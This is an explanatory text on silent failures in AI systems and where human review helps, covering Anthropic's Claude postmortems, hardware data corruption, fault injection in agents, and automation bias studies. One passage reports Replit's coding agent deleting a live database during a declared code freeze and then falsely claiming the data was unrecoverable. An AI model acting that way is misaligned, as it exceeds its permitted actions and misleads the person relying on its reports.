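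About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing bug had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests misrouted could have been much smaller. If 1% of requests are misrouted independently, someone who sends 36 of them has a 30% chance of being affected. But the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, and some users were affected far more than the average suggests. The misrouted share of requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

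The compiler bug affected how the software chooses the next token, which it does by keeping only the most probable candidates and drawing from them. Some steps computed probabilities with 16 bits and others with 32, so they could rank different tokens first. In a simplified example, the top token has a probability of 0.5012, which rounds to 0.5 in the 16-bit format. If one step finds a maximum of 0.5012 and another uses the rounded value but keeps only tokens that reach that maximum, the second step drops the best token. Anthropic noticed dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was now unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. This search sometimes returned completely wrong results,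 though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first, and it gives several reasons why these measures missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still pass a test. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but when complaints jumped that day, nobody immediately connected them to the change.

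Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A rough calculation shows how hard noise makes it to detect misrouting. Suppose a model gets 80% of benchmark questions right on the proper servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, average accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points. To distinguish that drop from chance, a tester would need about 480,000 questions before the change and as many after it. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, about 1,200 questions before and 1,200 after would be enough, but the tester would have to run the second set within that hour.

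### A second postmortem, in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code led to another investigation the following spring. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traces them to three changes in the product and says the interface through which other companies use its models was unaffected.

Only one of the three was a glitch in the sense used here, and Bai (2026) describes it in *Anthropic resetta i limiti di utilizzo dopo aver confermato*. On 26 March Anthropic tried to save computation by deleting Claude's older reasoning when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The code should have done this once but did it again on every later turn, so Claude went on editing files without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug also used up customers' allowances faster. Two unrelated internal experiments hid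 it from the engineers trying to reproduce it.

Two of the three changes that Bai calls bugs did what Anthropic intended. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and it later told the model to write less. Both changes made some answers worse. A search for broken code would not have found either, since the code was working. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by 20 April.

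*Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, an article in the engineering newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's tests missed real declines twice in seven months, and that the company learned of both from its users. The article contrasts these with failures that return an error code, which customers' software can detect and route around. But error codes can also be misleading. On 2 June 2026, a broken rate limiter at OpenAI rejected requests for about fifty minutes with the code for "too many requests", and software that took the code literally would have kept waiting.

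Some failures are silent, meaning that they raise no alarm because the system keeps producing plausible output. How common they are is not well established. Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, but the incidents were not randomly selected, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The collection also includes cases in which the equipment worked properly, such as invented court citations, and failures in at least one of its six categories are silent by definition.

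### Hardware that returns wrong results

A processor can also return a wrong result without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Server memory usually stores extra bits that reveal when a bit has flipped, but the circuits that do arithmetic often have no such protection. A small manufacturing defect may affect only certain instructions or numbers, and may appear only after the chip has aged.

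*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how files were disappearing from a database at Meta. Engineers traced the loss to one processor core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software treated files with a computed size of zero as empty and skipped them. Tests across hundreds of thousands of Meta's machines found hundreds of defective processors. *Cores That Don't Count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few defective cores per several thousand machines at Google.

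Those studies concern ordinary processors. Training a large model uses thousands of specialised chips. Each chip calculates an adjustment to the model's parameters from its share of the examples. The chips then combine their adjustments, so an error on one chip can reach every copy of the model. Some errors are obvious. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will usually wreck the calculation. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.50000006, a change that nobody will notice and that rarely matters. The dangerous errors are between these extremes, large enough to harm training but too small to be obvious.

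If each chip corrupts a result once in 100,000 hours on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has

10,000 / 100,000 = 0.1

corruptions an hour, or one every ten hours. If corruptions are independent, the chance of a full day without one is about 9%. A single chip running alone would go more than eleven years between corruptions, so the owner of one machine may never meet the problem that the owner of the cluster meets twice a day.

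Individual chips can differ widely from this average. If one chip in a thousand is defective and the rest are sound, ten chips cause all the corruptions, each about once in 100 hours. Removing those ten solves the problem, but finding them is slow. A test that triggers the defect as often as normal work does must run for about 300 hours to have a 95% chance of catching a given bad chip. Tests that concentrate on the vulnerable instructions can be much quicker, if those instructions are known.

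Published training records suggest a lower rate than the invented one. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That is about one per 3.5 million chip-hours, or roughly one every two weeks in a cluster of 10,000 chips. In its technical report on the first Gemini models (2023), Google likewise expected such corruption to affect training every week or two. Both figures include only corruption that engineers detected, so the true rates could be much higher.

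*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on healthy machines with models trained on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of undetected calculation errors. In most cases the errors in individual calculations were small, but the models could still end up with different parameters, and on some machines the training loss jumped. Different parameters are not necessarily worse, since changing the random seed also produces different parameters. A smooth loss curve therefore does not prove that the hardware was sound or show that a fault did harm.

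### Checking inputs and running reference cases

Glitches in the data are the easiest to catch if the checks run early enough. The hospital should reject a haemoglobin value of 75 grams per decilitre as impossible, but a check can catch it only before the pipeline limits the value to 20. For the same reason, the hospital has to count empty fields before it fills them. If a third of letters normally lack a blood result and one morning all of them do, the laboratory link has probably failed.

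Some wrong values are plausible for one patient but not for many. A weight of 165 could be a heavy patient in kilograms or an average one in pounds, but twenty such patients in a row suggest that the unit has changed. The checks must therefore compare each day's values as a group with those in the training data. To find training-serving skew, the hospital can save the features that the live system computed, recompute them later with the training code and look for differences. If the laboratory swaps two patients' results, no check on the numbers alone will find the error, because every value stays in range and the averages don't change.

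A fixed reference case is a stored input with a known correct output. The hospital could keep 50 letters and send them through the whole system, from scanner to queue, every morning and after every software change. A classifier should give each letter the same score as before. With a language model, ordinary rounding differences can alter the wording, so the comparison has to use the chosen queue or allow a small tolerance in the probabilities. Reference cases would expose a scanner that drops pages. They would also have helped with the library bug that Bajaj describes, since a test with a few tokens and ratios worked out by hand immediately shows the wrong total. But the stored letters still contain haemoglobin in the old unit, so they would pass on the Monday when the laboratory changes over. Input checks are needed to detect changes like this in the incoming data.

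Reference cases also miss faults that affect few requests. If the hospital's supplier had the routing bug at its initial 0.8%, a set of 300 cases would have a 91% chance of sending at least one to a wrong server. But if accuracy on those servers were 20 percentage points lower, the set would produce only about half an extra wrong answer on average, too few to distinguish from chance. Sending the cases to each group of servers separately works much better, because about 80 cases per group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Only the company that runs the servers can do this, and Anthropic now says it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

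Outsiders can at least ask a model the same questions regularly and look for changes. Tech Trenches describes LiveNerf, a public project that puts the same 78 questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day, with a second model as a control. It showed no change up to 23 October 2026. The project always sets the same amount of reasoning, so it would miss a change in the default, such as the one in March. Its author has also marked eight answers in its key as apparently wrong and thirty questions as ambiguous. Wrong answers in the key do less harm here than in a benchmark, because the project looks for changes over time and uses the same key every day.

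### Comparing machines and releasing gradually

Running the same calculation on two machines can reveal a fault that a single machine would repeat. Anthropic's engineers isolated their compiler bug with a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. The second run has to use separate hardware. Hochschild and colleagues report a defective core that encrypted data wrongly and decrypted it with the matching error, so decrypting on the same core returned the original text, while decrypting on any other core produced gibberish.

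Repeating an entire training run would double the computing required, so operators repeat only a sample. If an operator repeats 1% of a cluster's calculations on other chips, it catches about 1% of one-off corruptions, but it will eventually catch a chip that keeps corrupting results. A customer can similarly compare the outputs of the same language model at two hosting companies. This comparison can't detect faults that both copies share, such as a wrong unit in the input or a bug in common software. A different model is a poor substitute for a second copy, because disagreement may come from what the two models learned. Agreement between different models is also weak evidence that they are correct. Tech Trenches cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time.

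In a limited release, or canary release, engineers give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results with everyone else's on the same days. This works best when they measure a specific symptom. Suppose one normal answer in 10,000 contains an unexpected foreign character, and a bug in the new version adds such a character to another one in every 1,000. Among 20,000 answers from each version, the hospital's supplier would expect about 2 with the character from the old version and 22 from the new one. The same bug would barely change average accuracy. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, which should catch similar faults.

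Releasing a change to a small group first misses faults that appear only under conditions the group doesn't produce. Claude Code's deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a trial of short sessions would have missed it. The routing bug affected few requests until a load-balancing change more than three weeks later made it much worse. The approximate search failed only at certain batch sizes, which depend on how many people are using a server.

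### Deliberate fault injection

Engineers can also use fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and watching how the system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use. Fault injection shows whether the system would detect and handle a given glitch, but it does not find the glitches the system already has.

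AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), injects faults into AI agents by intercepting the traffic between the agent and the model and altering the model's replies, without changing the agent's code. Its six basic faults are server errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30% of their length, garbled characters and replies in the wrong format. Each can affect either the text or a tool call, and can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls or at random with 30% probability. That makes 48 configurations, and 17 more combine faults or place them at chosen points.

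The developers tested five agent systems with four models. For four of the systems, this table gives the fall in the share of HumanEval programming exercises that each solved at the first attempt, in percentage points, averaged over the fault configurations:

| Agent system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (stages in a fixed order) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
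| MAD (several agents debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (agents converse) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder is the most fragile system with all four models, by a wide margin. Of the other three, EvoMAC loses least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but most with the other models. The developers' own figures therefore only partly support their claim that the order of the systems is the same for every model, and their conclusion that an agent's design, not its model, determines how well it withstands faults. MapCoder's fixed sequence of stages seems to be a weakness, probably because a damaged reply at one stage becomes the input to the next and nothing sends the work back. If each call has a 30% chance of a fault, a sequence of four calls has only a 24% chance of avoiding one. Differences among the other three designs are too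 small and inconsistent to guide a buyer. The fifth system, Mini-SE, lost only 0.9 points, but it was tested on a different, harder benchmark, where an agent that solves few tasks even without faults can't lose many points.

The type of fault matters as well. Agents generally noticed server errors and timeouts and tried again. Shortened replies did the most damage, because they looked like valid output and the agent carried on with them. Later diagnosis identified them with only 4.3% accuracy, compared with roughly 50% for all faults together. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar pattern for faults in tools. Averaged over five agent configurations, agents passed about 92% of trials when a tool failed to run properly and about 48% when it ran but returned bad data. Each configuration had only ten trials per fault, but the gap is too large for the small sample to explain.

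Logs offer limited help in identifying faults in AI agents. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) gave models 275 records of agents at work, most with one of ten injected faults, and asked which fault had occurred. Because the faults were injected, the testers knew the correct answers and could score the models. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time.

None of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary use. AgentChaos averages over its configurations, including those with a fault on every call, which is like an agent whose password has expired. The loss a user should expect depends on how often each fault occurs, and can be written as

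Σ q_f D_f,

where q_f is the share of tasks that meet fault f and D_f is the fall in success when they do. If shortened replies affect one task in 1,000 and halve the success rate from 80% to 40%, they cost 0.04 percentage points overall. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tries to supply realistic frequencies by drawing its faults from incidents in 1,774 public software projects that connect agents to tools. Reported incidents are still an imperfect guide, since people can only report the faults they notice.

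The hospital can test its own checks by injecting faults. In a copy of the pipeline, where no patients would be affected, it could multiply every haemoglobin value by ten, blank the field, drop second pages and swap the results of two patients. The range check should catch the multiplied values, the count of empty fields should catch the blanks and the reference letters should catch the missing pages. None of the checks described so far would catch the swapped results. For that, the hospital needs a check that the name on each result matches the name on the letter, or a person who reads both.

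## Deciding where a person must check the output

A person who compares the name on a blood result with the name on the letter can stop an error that every automatic check has missed. But reading takes time, and few organisations can have someone read everything their software produces. Which outputs need a reader depends not only on the error rate but also on whether anyone can stop an error before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo the effect afterwards. Suppose a classifier puts an urgent letter in the routine queue. A nurse who reads the queue that afternoon can move the letter before the patient is affected, but if nobody reads it and the patient waits four months with a growing tumour, the error can be fatal.

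### Three levels of human involvement

With approval before action, which engineers call a human in the loop, a person must approve an output before it takes effect. With supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse what it does. With no human check, outputs take effect directly, and people learn of errors from complaints or later audits.

Supervision works only if the person notices the error and acts before the harm is done. Suppose a nurse reads the routine queue once a week, and a patient whose letter is there by mistake needs care within two days. If letters arrive evenly through the week, the nurse will read only 2/7 of such letters, or 29%, in time. Drivers have only seconds to act. Cummings describes fatal crashes in which automated driving software failed and the drivers, who could have intervened, were inattentive and did not realise that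 the car still needed their judgement.

An organisation can choose a level of human checking for each kind of action rather than for the whole system. An airline's AI agent might look up fares with no check, change seats under supervision because customers can change back, and need approval for any refund above a set amount.

### Probability times severity

Engineers compare such choices by their risk:

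risk = probability of failure × expected severity of a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues use this formula, from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), to score agents that break rules. In an invented example, a company's agent sends 5% of its reminder messages on the wrong day, and each mistake costs about $1. The agent also clears out old records, but one clear-out in 10,000 deletes live records, which costs $100,000. The risk is $0.05 per reminder and $10 per clear-out, so a clear-out carries 200 times the risk of a reminder even though it fails 500 times less often.

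A reviewer reduces the chance of a wrong clear-out, while a backup reduces the loss it causes. If a person must approve each clear-out and catches 80% of the wrong ones, the risk falls from $10 to $2. If a backup instead limits the loss to $200, the risk falls to $0.02. Making an action reversible can therefore reduce risk far more than having somebody approve it, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

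The formula needs a realistic scale of severity. Rabanser and colleagues weight each rule violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so four minor violations count as much as one of the worst kind. Most owners would rather have four more misfiled tickets than lose a customer database. An expected value can also make a rare catastrophe look tolerable, so Rabanser and colleagues treat rule violations as a separate limit.

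### A chatbot, a consultancy report and a deleted database

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, but it linked to a page that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within a week and did not get the reduced fare. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

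No employee checked the reply before Moffatt relied on it. Moffatt telephoned the airline the same day to ask about the size of the discount, but there is no evidence that the employee who answered mentioned the deadline. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, so the airline could not count on them to catch the error. The harm was small and money could repair it, although the same reply to 1,000 customers would have cost 1,000 times as much. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it could have been a learned model or a fixed script.

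The second case involved many people. In December 2024 the Australian government commissioned Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules requiring some people to meet obligations, such as looking for work, to keep their benefits. Letters later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that Deloitte used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that Deloitte confirmed the tools had probably contributed to errors in the report. The references included two books attributed to a legal scholar, Lisa Burton Crawford, who said that neither exists. The errors were still in the report when Deloitte delivered it and when the department published it. An academic outside both organisations noticed them, and a journalist told the department in August 2025.

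The department demanded that Deloitte return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. Paoli (2025) gives the price of the whole report as US$290,000. A corrected version that removed more than a dozen of the errors appeared on 3 October, according to the Australian news site Region. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings.

Reviewers probably read the report for its argument and assumed that a properly formatted reference was real. Looking up a title in a library catalogue takes a minute, but somebody has to do it for every title. An accounting professor told CFO Dive that firms must review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. That is a sensible guide to how much effort to spend, but it may lead reviewers to look for the wrong errors, because interns seldom cite books that don't exist.

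In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database. He wrote on SaaStr that the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. He was supervising the agent closely, but it could run a destructive command without his approval. An instruction to a language model is only text in its input, and nothing in the software prevented the deletion.

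Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then falsely told Lemkin he could not restore the data, and that he recovered it by hand. The Stack points out that Replit's own guide already described how to return an application and its database to an earlier state. Lemkin might have given up on the data if he had kept believing the agent. Anyone checking whether damage is permanent should therefore consult a source other than the system that caused it.

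| Case | Who could have stopped the error in time | Whether anyone could undo the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Nobody at the airline | Yes, with money |
| Deloitte's report | Deloitte's staff and the department's officials | Mostly, by publishing a corrected version, though readers had used the first one for about three months |
| Replit's agent | Nobody, because the command ran at once | Yes, by restoring the data |

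The three cases need different remedies. An airline can't approve every chatbot reply, but it can make the chatbot quote the published policy and can honour what the chatbot promised when it gets something wrong. Deloitte already had people who could approve the text and needed them to check each reference. Replit's remedy, according to its current documentation, is to connect an agent's sessions to a separate development database, so that later development changes do not directly modify live data. To restore a backup of the live data, a user has to read a warning and type the word "restore".

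### How many errors get past the reviewer

Deloitte's experience raises the question of how much a reviewer actually catches. The catch rate c is the share of errors that reviewers stop. If they read N outputs and a share p are wrong, the number of errors that pass is

N × p × (1 − c).

Here is an invented example with 10,000 outputs:

| Model and reviewers | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Outputs read per error caught |
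|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, 80% caught | 500 | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| 1% errors, 80% caught | 100 | 80 | 20 | 125 |
| 1% errors, 30% caught | 100 | 30 | 70 | 333 |

If a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewers catch 80% of them, 100 errors pass. Replacing it with a model that makes a fifth as many errors cuts that number to 20 if reviewers stay as alert as before. If they get used to seeing correct outputs and their catch rate falls to 30%, 70 pass. At a catch rate of zero, 100 would pass again, and the organisation would have paid for a better model and 10,000 readings without reducing the number of errors that pass. Had reviewers caught 90% of the first model's errors, only 50 would have passed, so switching to the better model would have raised the number to 70 if their catch rate then fell to 30%.

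Cook, in *The valley of medium reliability*, gives satellite navigation as an everyday example. When it was poor, drivers did not follow it blindly. When it improved a little, they trusted it more than it deserved, and it became dangerous. Further improvement made it safer again. The table shows when such a valley can occur, but whether one does depends on how quickly attention falls as errors become rarer.

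Reviewers also change some outputs that were right. If they overrule 1% of correct outputs, they introduce 95 errors with the first model and 99 with the second. Review still reduces the first model's total errors from 500 to 195 if reviewers catch 80% of the original errors, but it raises the second model's total from 100 to 169 if they catch 30%. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it stops are much worse than the ones it introduces, but an organisation can't know this without counting both.

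Attention falls fastest when approval is the reviewer's whole job. Mikey Dickerson, a former US government technologist, argues in an opinion piece for Military Times that giving a person nothing to do but approve a machine's actions is a design failure. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. It often stopped with an obscure error message, and operators pressed a key to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. They did the same when the malfunctions were real. There were six overdoses, three of them fatal. The Therac-25 ran ordinary programmed software, so the case is evidence about the operators' habit, not about machine learning. It also doesn't show that approval never works, because the operators could not tell a serious message from a trivial one.

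### What happens when the advice is wrong

Several experiments have measured how often clinicians catch wrong advice by deliberately giving them some. They test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. In the best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

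| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is effectively the share of errors the radiologists caught, and even the most experienced caught fewer than half. But the gap between the columns is larger than the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions helped. Measuring that harm would require knowing how the same radiologists grade the same images without suggestions.

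Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than clinical systems make. The high error rate could have led the study to overstate or understate how often radiologists miss errors in practice. It gave them more chances to notice that the advice was poor, so they might catch an even smaller share of errors in a clinic where errors are rare.

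In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% normal without the marks and 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. These percentages come from only 30 readings per group with the marks and 30 without, so the marks could still have had a moderate effect on very experienced readers. Still, experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment.

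Software can also mislead reviewers when it fails to mark a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. A reviewer who looks only at what the software marks can't catch what it misses. The researchers chose the cases to include many such errors, so the study gives no estimate of how often this happens in practice.

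The advice in these studies was a grade or a mark on an image. A language model also supplies an argument, which takes longer to check. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of physicians who could consult ChatGPT-4o about written cases. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025, and all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. One group got the model's ordinary suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The group given the errors reasoned less accurately. A talk abstract, KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), gives the difference as 14 percentage points and describes it as a comparison with unassisted physicians. But the comparison group had error-free advice, so this gap also includes the benefit of good suggestions.

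The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by confident errors after such a course. It can't show whether the course reduced the effect, because every participant had taken it. In another trial reported in the same talk abstract, teaching physicians about AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points, so training can be valuable even if physicians remain vulnerable to confident errors.

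Warnings also have limits. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Explanations don't consistently help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. Wrong advice from humans may be just as misleading. In an experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A second person's signature may therefore add less assurance than it seems to if that person has already seen the first signature.

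### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two in decision tasks, and to do better in creating content. Adding the AI improved the result when people were better on their own, but adding people made it worse when the AI was better.

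This pattern fits the arithmetic of wrong overrides. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can improve its output only by recognising its mistakes, and will often miss them. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and models have improved a great deal since, so it should now be more common for the reviewer to be less accurate than the model.

A trial that Sánchez reviews shows the same gap in medicine. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with ordinary reference sources, and the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This does not prove that hospitals should remove the physicians, because the researchers had already selected and written down the relevant facts, which a doctor in a clinic has to find. Later results are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial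 Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

A reviewer is most useful when they have information the model lacks. For example, a nurse who calls a patient about a vague referral letter can learn that the patient has started losing feeling in both legs, which rereading the letter would not reveal.

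### Evidence that supported reading can work

The best evidence in favour of AI-supported checking comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported reading. The AI scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read those with the highest risk. Sánchez gives these results:

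| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings are a stronger test of AI support than the number found at screening, because screening missed them, while the extra cancers found might never have caused harm. The rate of cancers between screenings was about 12% lower with AI-supported reading, with a range of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI support is not appreciably worse on this measure, but not that it is better. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment, and it tested only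 one AI system in one national programme.

MASAI and the experiments with wrong advice can both be right. Suppose a radiologist working alone is right on 80% of images, on 90% when the AI is right and on 25% when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong on 5% of images, the radiologist with AI is right on

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 25% = 86.8%,

which is better than working alone despite strong automation bias. The AI would have to be wrong on more than about 15% of images before it did harm overall. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. MASAI measured the overall result with errors at their natural rate, while Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when an error occurs. A hospital needs to know both, because the average benefit does not help the patient whose image the AI misread.

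The tasks also differed in how easily a person could check the output. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on an image in seconds. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped more in detection than in open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching it. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with the finding that people defer more when checking is hard.

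Some evidence from ordinary practice is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases for specialists. Researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and could do little better than chance. This suggests that the chatbot caused no large, systematic change in decisions. The researchers also call it compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments, but that is too strong, because copying would leave no trace in the notes if the assessments were mostly what the doctors would have written anyway. The trial also doesn't show what the doctors would do with a wrong assessment.

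### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer's catch rate can also fall because the reviewer loses skill. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. The standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Software that marks possible growths on the screen raises this share, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews.

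Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres began using it routinely. Across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have relied on the marks and looked less carefully without them. But the study was not a randomised trial. If doctors had tended to turn the software on for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also have contributed, and three months is too short to show whether any loss lasts. Sánchez found no other study that measured this loss directly, and rightly treats the result as an early signal.

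Even a modest loss of skill would matter for human checks, because organisations often count on people to take over when the software fails. A clinic could guard against it by regularly having doctors do some examinations without the software and recording the results. Choosing those examinations at random would also remove the main weakness of the Polish comparison.

### Four designs for the check

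Having a person review every output is the simplest design and the easiest to explain to an auditor. Reviewers see even the errors that no confidence score would flag. But this design is also the most likely to exhaust them, because with a good model they read hundreds of correct outputs for each error they stop.

The second design sends people only the outputs with low confidence scores. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors, and the 2,000 outputs with the lowest scores contain 80 of them. Reviewers then see one error in every 25 outputs instead of one in every 100. If this raises their catch rate from 30% to 70%, they stop 56 errors instead of 30 while reading a fifth as many outputs. The other 20 errors always pass because nobody reviews them. If the confidence scores rank outputs no better than chance, the 2,000 outputs will contain only about 20 errors, and at a catch rate of 30%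 the reviewers will stop about 6.

Uncertainty alone is a poor rule for choosing cases, because it leaves out severity. If a check costs r and a failure costs s, a check is worth making when

p × c × s > r.

Suppose a check costs £2 and catches 70% of errors. If missing an urgent letter costs £10,000, the check is worth paying for when the chance of error is above about 1 in 3,500. If a false alarm costs £50, the chance of error must be above 5.7%. The hospital should therefore have people check the letters that the model puts in the routine queue, including many that it gives a low probability of being urgent, and leave most of the letters it marks urgent unchecked.

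In the third design, reviewers make their own judgement before they see the system's output, and disagreements go to another person. If the model is wrong on 1% of 10,000 outputs and the reviewer on 5%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 5 outputs. They disagree on about 590, of which 95 are the model's errors and 495 the reviewer's. In practice, their errors are unlikely to be independent, since an ambiguous letter can mislead both the model and the reviewer. This design also takes the most work, because the reviewer does the whole task every time and a third opinion is often needed.

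| Design, for 10,000 outputs with 100 model errors | Outputs people read | Model errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 100 |
| Everything, 30% caught | 10,000 | 70 |
| Least confident fifth, 70% caught | 2,000 | 44 |
| Independent first judgement, disagreements settled correctly | 10,000, and about 590 again | 5 |

These figures come from the invented catch rates, so they show how to compare designs, not which one is better. An independent judgement is useful only if the reviewer is also slow to abandon it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) describes trainee radiologists who graded mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their grades. Sometimes the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, which is a good reason to change a grade. In other cases they trusted the AI more than themselves,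 and this was the main reason when they changed only their confidence and not the grade. The hospital can keep the first judgement on record and have a third person settle any disagreement, so that the reviewer can't end it just by giving way.

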